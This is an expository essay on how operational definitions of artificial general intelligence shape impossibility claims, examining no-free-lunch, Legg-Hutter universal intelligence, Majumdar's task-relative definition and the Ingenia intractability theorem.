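# Operational definitions of AGI and the impossibility claims that depend on them

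## What a definition of AGI fixes and how an impossibility claim uses it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike a program that can only play chess or sort mail. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and that could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book defines AGI without reference to humans, requiring some self-understanding and self-control and the ability to solve varied problems and to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about at its creation.

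Most of the current dispute is about large language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the leading models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. Other writers hold that no large language model ever will. This is a capability impossibility claim, which says that a particular kind of system can never have a particular ability, not just that it doesn't have it yet. Such claims often follow from one definition of "AGI" but fail under another.

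An operational definition ties a term to the observations or tests that decide whether it applies. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who reached pressures that broke every existing gauge and so had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. In 1927 he proposed that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) gives his favourite example, length. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by the travel time of light, so strictly these are two concepts of length and should have two names. Bridgman allowed one name in practice, as long as the two operations gave the same numbers wherever both could be used. Philosophers now mostly regard the full doctrine as extreme and outmoded.

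Bridgman's practical condition is still a useful check. By his standard, tests that disagree about the same system are tests of different things, and tests for AGI do disagree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, human psychological testing or the efficiency of learning did not. One person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exact verdicts are not very reliable, but the disagreement between definitions still matters under Bridgman's standard.

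### The choices inside a definition

Aguilera Briones counts at least three hidden parameters in "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A fuller list of parameters has seven entries.

A definition of AGI fixes which system is tested, which can be a bare model or the model together with its tools, memory and any further training. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its components and the components may not be cleanly separable. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, the software around it that controls memory, tools and number of attempts. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

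Definitions of AGI also differ in which tasks they count. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Other definitions count only cognitive tasks, or count professions. Definitions can also grade generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the "Levels of AGI" framework of Morris and colleagues, which has two grades (narrow and general), with a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that has five, the highest being the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

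A definition must also specify whether the system has to be able to do these tasks already or only be able to learn them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use this distinction as one axis of a map of definitions. The other axis is scope, which can be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Together, the axes give eight possible meanings, even without specifying a required score.

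The choice of comparison human matters as much. Aguilera Briones notes that the threshold depends on whether a definition measures the machine against a median adult, a well-educated adult, an expert in the field or all of humanity together. All of humanity is a strange standard, because the abilities of all humans combined far exceed those of any one person.

Definitions that share a comparison group can still set very different bars for success. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring ten cognitive faculties against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that beats the sample's median on all ten faculties could be far less capable than one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. The bar should also include reliability, since a language model can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next.

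It is easy to forget to specify the resources a system may use, such as time, energy, attempts, examples to learn from, and tools. A test meant to measure memory for historical events will measure searching instead if the system may search the internet. Burnell and colleagues therefore want the human participants to have the same tools as the machine.

Last, a definition can be based on performance or on inner process. "Levels of AGI" counts only what a system accomplishes. Other definitions depend entirely on how a system gets its answers, or on whether it experiences anything while doing so. Goldfeder and colleagues mention subjective experience as a possible third axis but set it aside, arguing that it offers no falsifiable test.

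The table shows how some current definitions settle four of these choices. The middle two definitions come from expert surveys and forecasting work.

| Definition | Tasks | Do or learn | Comparison human | Success bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Do | Humans, not specified further | Outperform |
| High-level machine intelligence | Most human professions | Do | A typical human | At least as well |
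| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Do, with learning new skills as one of the tasks | The best human professionals | Match or exceed |
| *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | Do | A well-educated adult | Match or exceed |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | Do, with learning as one of the faculties | Adults with at least upper secondary education | A position in the human distribution, with no single cut-off |

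### The common form of the argument

Nearly every impossibility claim about AGI has the same skeleton:

1. AGI requires ability C.
2. No system of kind S can have C.
3. So no system of kind S is AGI.

The argument is valid, so any disagreement has to be about the premises. A stronger C makes the second premise easier to defend, because fewer systems could have such an ability, but it makes the first premise harder to defend, because fewer people would agree that AGI needs it.

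Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* illustrates the trade-off. As Rapaport (2023) sets out their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they argue that engineering human-level intelligence requires a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system. That system is complex in a technical sense, and they hold that no mathematics can predictively model such systems, so AGI is impossible. Here C is something close to perfect emulation, and Rapaport asks whether that is anyone's goal. He distinguishes emulating an agent, which means going through the same inner process, from simulating it, which means producing the same outputs by any route. He thinks most AI researchers want only to simulate. A self-driving car, for example, does not need a mathematical proof of safety to have fewer serious accidents than imperfect human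 drivers.

If Landgrebe and Smith weakened C to "behaves somewhere within the human range", few people would dispute the first premise. But the second would need a new defence, because the unpredictability of brains does not show that only brains can produce behaviour in that range. An argument that uses the strong C in one premise and the weak C in the other is invalid, and the switch is easy to miss when both are called "human-level intelligence".

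An impossibility result for one definition of AGI also applies to any stricter definition. Suppose every system that meets definition A also meets definition B, so that A is the stricter of the two. If no system of kind S can meet B, then none can meet A. But a proof that none can meet A leaves open whether some can meet B.

Burnell and colleagues use two bars, the median and the 99th percentile, across ten faculties. Any system at the 99th percentile on all ten is also above the median on all ten. A proof that language models can never beat the median would therefore rule out the 99th percentile too, but a proof that they can never reach the 99th percentile would not rule out beating the median. Similarly, a proof that no system can do every possible task does not rule out meeting a definition with a limited set of tasks.

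In many pairs of definitions, neither implies the other. Matching a well-educated adult on cognitive tests does not show that a system outperforms surgeons and tax lawyers at their jobs. A system could also do most paid work and still be worse than that adult at storing new memories. *A Definition of AGI* explicitly describes its subject as human-level AI, not economically valuable AI. An impossibility result under one such definition does not transfer to the other, so claiming impossibility under both requires a separate argument for each.

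### Five strengths of "impossible", and two ways for a definition to fail

The word "impossible" varies too. From strongest to weakest:

1. Impossible in logic. The definition contradicts itself. No system can outperform every system, itself included.
2. Impossible for any computer. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Extra memory does not help.
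3. Impossible for one architecture. If a network trained only on text could never acquire some ability, a network with a camera and a body still might.
4. Impossible within given resources. The system could do it with unlimited time, data or energy, and nobody has those.
5. Not yet done.

An impossibility result at one level of the list also holds at the levels below it, but not necessarily at those above. For this reason, Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. To show that it is logically impossible, they would have to rule out kinds of model that nobody has invented.

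People also talk past each other when they have different limits in mind. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that human intelligence is not general. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that with finite memory, time and attention, humans manage only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, because the objection rules out only what no computer could do, while the reply is about what a computer with limited resources can do.

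A definition of AGI can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is to be trivially met, meaning that systems nobody would call generally intelligent already satisfy it. "Outperforms humans on a set of tasks" has this fault whenever the person making the claim also picks the tasks, since a pocket calculator outperforms humans at long division. Aguilera Briones argues that passing a definition is meaningless if no system can fail it.

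A definition is unreachable if no possible system, or no human being, could satisfy it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) observes that humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality, because their competence depends heavily on the narrow range of tasks that ecology and culture have fitted them for. A definition that required equal competence at every kind of task would therefore exclude people as well as machines. Impossibility claims based on unreachable definitions are true but easy to make. A commenter in The Hinternet, an online magazine, pointed out that one can always exclude machines permanently by adding some ineffable or human-specific criterion.

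### A worked example: Karakalpak and the word "bow"

The reader was replying to the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu, who argued in a 2025 essay in The Hinternet that AGI is impossible. He started from a definition ChatGPT had given him, which describes AGI as a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do".

Smith-Ruiu wrote that speaking Karakalpak is an intellectual task that humans do. About 870,000 people speak this Turkic language, mostly in a province of Uzbekistan. In March 2025 ChatGPT could not help him with its grammar and sometimes passed off Turkish examples as Karakalpak, so ChatGPT was not yet AGI. Smith-Ruiu treated this failure as temporary. He thought it obvious that by 2027 AI would competently analyse a well-written Karakalpak sentence.

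The argument for "never" rests on dividing human tasks more and more finely. Karakalpak shades into its neighbours, and there may be a village whose speech is neither clearly Karakalpak nor clearly something else. Speaking as the villagers do is also a human task. Families and couples have their own languages too. Five-year-old twins decide to call cows "bows" because of the face their mother makes when they say it, and lovers say "cleepy" for "sleepy". Nobody has written these languages down, new ones appear all the time, and no system could know them all. Anyone who declares that AGI has arrived is therefore making an arbitrary "call" about which human activities count.

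His report about ChatGPT fits what others measured at the time. *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) tested models on middle- and high-school questions in eight Turkic languages, nearly all with four answer choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model and the best of those tested, averaged 75.3% in Karakalpak. It scored 95.6% on physics but 42.2% on Karakalpak language and literature, where guessing would give about 25%. In Crimean Tatar, a related language, models got most answers right but wrote their explanations in a mixture of Crimean Tatar and Turkish. These results are for models that are now two years old, and they are relevant only to the "not yet" part of the argument.

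The "never" part depends on three of the choices above.

A definition of AGI needs to specify which humans the system is compared with. "Any intellectual task that a human can do" can mean everything that some particular human can do, or everything that at least one human somewhere can do. Smith-Ruiu needs the second meaning, since most people know no Karakalpak and nobody outside the family knows about the bows. That meaning sets the standard at the combined abilities of the whole species. The definition is then unreachable in the sense that no human meets it, and it excludes Smith-Ruiu as well as ChatGPT. The Karakalpak case matters little under the framework of Burnell and colleagues, which requires mastery of at least one language for comprehension, places the number of languages known under memory, and counts the ability to learn new ones separately.

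A definition of AGI also has to fix whether a system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it. Smith-Ruiu foresaw the reply that engineers could quickly reconfigure a system for the village dialect. He answered that there are always infinitely many such reconfigurations still to make, and that by the same reasoning a system that knows only English would already be AGI, because someone could reconfigure it for Russian. This is a fair objection to a definition that sets no limit on the resources for learning, but not to one that does. If a system has to pick up an unfamiliar language from, say, a week with a speaker, then the English-only system passes or fails on what it learns in that week, and the infinitely many other languages are no more of an obstacle than they are for a human linguist. A limit would also distinguish learning by the system from engineering by other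 people. *Open Language Data Initiative* (2024) produced Karakalpak translation models by retraining an existing network on the language. Whether that shows the network learning Karakalpak or a team building a new system depends on what the definition counts as the system.

In a follow-up in The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu conceded the main point, that defenders of AGI never meant a system that must already do everything. They mean one that is "capable in principle of learning" any intellectual task, as a linguist could learn Karakalpak on first meeting it. He accepted that the private languages of the bedroom could also, in principle, be learned. Learning an unfamiliar language is an intellectual task that humans do, so any system that met the old definition would also meet the new one. The old definition is therefore stricter, and by the rule above, his first argument does not carry over to the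 new one. A new argument would have to show that machines cannot learn such things. One commenter in the Hinternet discussion did assert that AI will never learn a language without existing data from it, and another replied that this begs the question.

The part of the argument that survives is about access. Nobody can learn "cleepy" without hearing it, and a linguist outside the bedroom door is no better placed than the machine. Smith-Ruiu's first essay even says that AGI would be possible under universal surveillance with neural implants, because the machine would then learn the rules of every private game as soon as the players do. His impossibility is therefore one of resources, the fourth on the list.

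The third choice is which tasks count. Smith-Ruiu admitted in the follow-up that he had let the word "intellectual" drop out, so that "any intellectual task" became "any task". His example of the twins depends on the wider wording. If only intellectual tasks count, all that remains of the twins' game is the fact that "bow" means cow, which anyone can tell a machine in one sentence. If any task counts, the task includes enjoying the mother's reaction, and C becomes having an emotional experience. This makes the second premise look stronger, but hardly any of AGI's defenders would grant the first, and a definition based on performance doesn't involve emotional experience at all.

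Smith-Ruiu chose to "double down" on this. He wrote that people wish to have theorems named after them, or to prove a stepfather wrong, rather than to perform intellectual tasks. His example is a boy who won a world competition in adding four-digit numbers and was visibly full of nerves and joy. Smith-Ruiu is probably right about why the boy adds, but that doesn't imply that machines can't add, and they do.

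The remark is a valid objection to anyone who infers "machines can do whatever people do" from "machines can do any intellectual task", and that inference was his stated worry from the start. His concern, he wrote, was that people undersell what humans do, not that they overestimate machines. He also charged that defenders blur "can" and "could" for ideological reasons, so that office work counts as human activity and the secret rites of a healer in Madagascar do not. The essays offer no evidence about anyone's motives, but this bias is easy to find. OpenAI's charter, for example, counts only economically valuable work.

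His observation about the "call" still holds after both changes. There is no natural list of human tasks, whether the system has to do them or learn them, and restoring the word "intellectual" does not supply one. Somebody has to draw up the list or a rule for sampling from it, and a different list can change whether the same machine counts as AGI.

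## Proofs about systems that can do every task

Some definitions of general intelligence avoid listing tasks by requiring a system to be able to solve any problem or learn anything. Mathematicians can define "everything" as an exact set and prove theorems about it. Most of these theorems are impossibility results, and they tend to apply to people as much as to machines, which limits what they can show about AGI.

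### The no-free-lunch theorem

The best-known result is the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved it for learning, and he and William Macready published a version for optimisation in 1997. In the learning version, all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen, if we average over every possible pattern and weight each pattern equally.

For example, suppose there are four inputs, each labeled "yes" or "no", which makes 16 possible labelings. A learner is given three of the labels and has to guess the fourth. Only two of the 16 labelings match the three it was given, one with "yes" for the remaining input and one with "no", so any guess is right for exactly one of them. Every learner therefore averages 50% across the two, the same as guessing by coin flip.

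The theorem depends on weighting all labelings equally. Suppose the inputs are four temperatures, −20, −15, −10 and −5 °C, and the label is whether a puddle freezes overnight. The learner has seen "yes" for −20, −10 and −5. Two labelings remain: one where the puddle also freezes at −15, and one where it freezes at every temperature except −15. Nobody would bet on these at even odds, but the theorem's average counts them equally. This is the same as assuming that a separate coin toss settled each label, and in such a world nobody could learn anything from experience. The theorem is compatible with a learner beating chance in a world with regularities, if the learner expects the right ones.

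Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that definitions of AGI that cover anything computable are not feasible. They are right that nothing could learn every possible pattern. In the small case, each guess fails on one of the two labelings, so no learner succeeds on both.

Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the point in terms of energy. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will outperform it. This requires the extra assumption that effort spent on one task does little for the others, but learning to read, for example, helps with law, medicine and cooking. They accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share a structure, and can harm it when they compete for the same capacity. Which effect is larger for a given set of tasks has to be measured and can't be deduced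 from the theorem.

A person guessing the last label also averages 50% over all labelings, so people fail the universal definition too, and anyone who thinks people are generally intelligent has to reject it. The theorem can refute the claim that some system can learn anything, but it can't show that machines fall short of people, because both average 50%. Showing that would require a task that people can do and machines can't.

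### A score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, kept the idea of counting every task but dropped the equal weights. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this into a formula. The agent sends actions to an environment, which can be a game, a maze or anything else a computer could simulate. It gets back observations and rewards, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The total reward in an environment never exceeds 1. The score of an agent π is

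$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is the set of all such computable environments, and V is the expected total reward of π in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the weight is 1/1,024 when K(μ) is 10 and about one millionth when K(μ) is 20.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests for people rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

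The formula gives sensible results in simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A much cruder agent, which keeps a table of which actions have worked well after which observations and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. Its method helps a little in a great many environments. So a narrow machine does not trivially meet a definition based on this score, and an agent can score well without succeeding everywhere.

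Nobody can compute the score exactly, though, because knowing K(μ) requires knowing that no shorter program describes the same environment. Running all the shorter programs would not always settle this, since some of them never stop, and Turing proved that no program can always tell those from programs that are merely slow. A search can find shorter descriptions, but it cannot always confirm that it has found the shortest.

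This is less serious than it sounds. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time. They point to the C-Test, a set of letter-sequence puzzles that uses such a measure and has given plausible results with human subjects.

The best possible agent, which Hutter called AIXI, is not computable either. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each one as in the formula, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can equal AIXI's score, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that programs can come as close as one likes, even within one part in a billion. In their version of the measure, rewards in the distant future count for very little, so a program only has to copy AIXI's early actions from a stored table. Such a table exists, although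 there is no general method for filling it in.

The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K has to be defined relative to a particular universal computer. This choice matters little for measuring the complexity of data, because if a 1,000-bit program lets one machine imitate another, switching to the first machine adds at most 1,000 bits to the description of anything. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI and the intelligence score have no comparable guarantee.

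The main construction starts from any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and uses a reference machine on which a very short program describes a particular world. This world looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but after the first deviation the agent never gets any reward again. An AIXI that uses this machine gives the punishing world a high probability from the start. If the policy is to do nothing, AIXI therefore does nothing, as long as it expects at least some small reward from that. Because it never deviates, it never finds out that it wouldn't be punished.

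The policy can also be bad. An AIXI tied to a policy that predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly does worse than random guessing, which gets half the digits right. With a bad enough policy, AIXI's intelligence score on an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

The measure itself is just as easy to rig. A reference machine can put 99.9% of the weight on a world where AIXI's usual first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine.

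Leike and Hutter fairly call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of a natural machine that excludes them. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to base one on how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he needed does not exist. A definition could require that a natural machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard. The rigged machines are also fairly close to ordinary ones by this measure. If a rigged machine makes AIXI follow the prescribed policy until its expected reward falls below 0.001, it needs only about ten extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine.

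This shows that the formula alone doesn't prevent doing nothing from scoring higher than AIXI, not that it would do so under a reasonable reference machine. Choosing the reference machine still means deciding which tasks count, and how much.

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, objects to measuring software on its own, because success also depends on the machine that interprets it and the world it acts in. He proposes treating mind, body and surroundings as one system and measuring how wide a range of tasks it can complete. One model is more general than another if it covers all the same tasks and more. This removes the reference machine between the agent and the world, and a computer can work out the result if the vocabulary for describing tasks is finite. But a chess computer and a five-year-old can each do things the other can't. Ranking them requires counting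 or weighting tasks, and the count seems to depend on how finely one divides them.

### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI*, from January 2026, makes this dependence part of the definition. Majumdar argues that "can solve any problem" is either impossible or empty. If the problems include every one that can be stated precisely, they include determining for every program whether it will stop, which no computer can do. If someone restricts the problems until a system can solve them all, the definition gets all its content from that restriction, and "universal problem solver" means only competence in a limited field.

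It is true that no system can do every task, and this applies to people as well, since nobody can solve every instance of the halting problem. But a definition of AGI limited to a set of tasks isn't necessarily empty, because those tasks can be demanding. "Can run ten kilometres in under 40 minutes" is relative to a distance and a time, and it is still informative because most people can't do it.

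Majumdar writes AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B) for the claim that an agent A is AGI relative to a set of tasks 𝒯, a probability distribution μ over those tasks, a performance measure Π and a budget B. The budget covers computing, memory, samples, time and tool use. In Majumdar's view, a claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false if it doesn't specify 𝒯, μ, Π and B.

The agent must then meet nine requirements. The most basic is breadth. On a task drawn at random from μ, the agent must reach a threshold score with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the definition allows. The agent must also adapt to new tasks, benefit from earlier ones, combine its skills and cope with small changes to a task. Finally, it must be able to pursue goals, use tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints. Some of these requirements have odd consequences. For example, access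 to tools must raise the agent's average score by a fixed amount, so an agent that already scored 100% without tools would not be AGI.

The theorem that gives the paper its title is that the same agent can be AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof is simple and correct. It puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well and then on a task it does badly. For example, even a chess program has breadth under a distribution that puts all the weight on chess.

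Majumdar also claims that AGI is fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can remove it. Suppose AGI requires success on 90% of tasks and a system succeeds on 95%. If 6% of the weight moves to a task the system can't do, taken proportionally from the existing mixture, the success rate falls to 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893, and the system fails. If only 5% moves, the rate is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the system still passes. Even if that 5% came entirely from tasks the system can do, the rate would fall only to 90%, which still meets the requirement.

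The theorem's conditions match this arithmetic better than its summary does. The theorem covers only shifts larger than δ, which is 10% here. An arbitrarily small shift can push a system below the bar only if the definition allows no failures or the system exactly meets the bar. Majumdar's definition requires δ to be greater than zero, so it allows some failures. For breadth, then, a system with a margin above the bar can tolerate some shift, and one at 99% would still meet the bar after any shift of up to 9%.

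The theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap. It concerns changes to the tasks themselves, such as rewording a question. Majumdar claims that an agent is not robust if such a change lowers its score too much on any nonzero share of tasks. But the requirement allows such failures on a share δ of tasks, so an agent that fails on 1% of tasks still meets it when δ is 5%. The last step of the proof works only when δ is zero.

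The practical worry behind these theorems is still reasonable. Office work can differ from exam questions by far more than 5%, and a system that passes the exam may fail at the job. Finding out whether it does requires measuring its performance on the job.

The bounded-transfer theorem compares an agent's average score on n practice tasks with its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution. On average, the gap between them is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much the trained agent depends on the particular tasks it practised. If I is 2, the limit is 0.2 for 100 practice tasks and 0.02 for 10,000. The theorem limits this gap, not what an agent can learn. A small I makes the gap small, so the formula implies the opposite of Majumdar's inference that practice scores can't certify broad transfer when I is small.

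An appendix does offer a limit on transfer itself, based on how much information the practice data contain about the new task. If the new task is drawn independently from the distribution, that information is zero, so the formula implies that practice never helps. That can't be right, and it contradicts Majumdar's requirement that an agent benefit from earlier tasks.

Majumdar's last main result is about certification and relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about programs that stop. The theorem shows that no procedure can always tell from a program's code whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others lack it. Majumdar concludes that no computable procedure can certify AGI, including one that an agent runs on itself, and that plans for self-improvement that depend on such a certificate are ill-posed.

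Rice's theorem probably does not apply to these agents. The theorem concerns programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents must stay within a fixed budget. If the budget limits the number of steps and the set of tasks is finite, a checker can run the agent on every task until it finishes or reaches the limit. The question is then decidable, though checking might take impractically long.

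Even where Rice's theorem applies, it only rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print "hello", but running a particular program can show that it does.

Rice's theorem also does not rule out answers that are very probably right. Suppose testers draw 1,000 tasks at random from the distribution and the system succeeds on 950. If its true success rate were below 90%, a result this good would occur less than once in a million attempts. This evidence falls short of proof, but licensing a surgeon or a pilot doesn't require proof either.

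In a separate theorem, Majumdar claims that an evaluator who doesn't know the task distribution can't do better than guessing in the worst case, however many tasks they sample, because a task that the system fails might never be drawn. But the proof requires this task to have a higher probability than the allowed failure rate. If that rate is 10%, 100 random draws would miss the task less than once in 30,000 times. A sample still can't reliably show whether a system passes when its failure rate is very close to the limit, and it gives no guarantee about a different distribution.

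Majumdar also calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors. That criticism is fair for forecasts that specify no tasks, but it doesn't apply to forecasts that include a test and a passing score.

### Whether people are general

The point that people fail universal definitions became the subject of a public dispute in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported. In an earlier talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed, LeCun said that Meta disliked the term AGI because human intelligence is "quite specialized", and that its researchers preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI.

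At Davos in January 2026, both men said that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). They disagreed about whether human intelligence is "general".

Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues set out the case at length in their paper. Evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, so they find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, but he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. People also can't navigate by echoes as some animals do.

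These examples show that people are far from the best possible performance at many tasks, but they don't affect a definition that uses human performance as its standard. A machine that plays chess as well as Carlsen has matched the best human player, whether or not Carlsen is "objectively" good.

Hassabis objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. But Hassabis's claim that brains can learn anything computable, given enough resources, is too strong if taken literally. No computer program can do that, and neither can brains if they work like one. For any program that always predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can run it at each step and output the digit it did not predict. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however much time and data it has.

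Hassabis may have meant the weaker claim that a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any computable procedure once someone had explained it. That is plausible, but a laptop with enough added memory can also run any program it is given, so a definition of general intelligence along these lines would be trivial to meet.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). An SAI can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability. They argue that a definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. In their view, definitions that cover everything computable are not feasible, and definitions modelled on people are inconsistent because they apply the word "general" to human intelligence, which they say isn't general. They also argue that definitions requiring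 a system to do everything, rather than be able to learn it, are hard to assess because the list of benchmarks never ends.

The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the name. Calling the same human-level target "human-like intelligence" would make it no harder to reach or measure. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the name of a whole field's goal matters, because the belief that people are general leads researchers to try to imitate them. That may be a good reason to choose another goal, but it isn't evidence that machines can't reach human-level intelligence.

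SAI's proposed measure, how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, is easier to test than the ability to do everything, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important and which new ones to include in the test. SAI also sets a higher bar than many definitions of AGI. A machine that learned every important human task exactly as well as people do would meet a definition based on matching people, but it would not be an SAI.

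## Proofs that machines cannot learn or compute what people do

Theorems about solving every possible task apply to people as much as to machines. To avoid this weakness, some writers start from abilities that people have and try to prove that no machine, or no language model, could acquire them.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition through machine learning is intractable. A problem is intractable if no method solves all its cases in a time that stays manageable as the cases get larger. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

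They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples at will from a distribution 𝒟. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The goal is a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

$$P(A \text{ responds to } s \text{ as a person might}) \;\ge\; \frac{h}{m} + \epsilon(n)$$

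The situation s is drawn at random and written as a string of n zeros and ones. There are m possible behaviours, and people might show h of them in that situation. The fraction h/m is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour blindly, so if two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, it is 25%. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If d is 2 and situations are 100 bits long, a success rate of 25.01% is enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, only with a probability that also shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

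Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low on purpose. If even this is infeasible, then so is every stricter standard of human-likeness.

The proof relies on a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Given a source of examples, each a string of bits labeled 0 or 1, the problem is to determine whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to hold. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

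Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could then give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They would run it several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best one. If that program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist; otherwise, one almost certainly wouldn't. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

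"Intractable" here means NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting a school timetable to a list of constraints. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it. Because the reduction uses random samples, the theorem assumes that even programs that make random choices can't solve every problem in NP quickly, which is widely accepted.

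The existence of human brains doesn't refute the theorem either. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human cognition is a computation and may be an efficient one. They claim that nobody can find the program from examples in a reasonable time.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the result depends on how 𝒟 is defined. Van Rooij and colleagues define 𝒟 as the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce Dr. Ingenia's task, but their proof lets 𝒟 be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction doesn't work. If the method has to handle every distribution that can be sampled quickly, the reduction works, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn from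 examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition".

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. It would also show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

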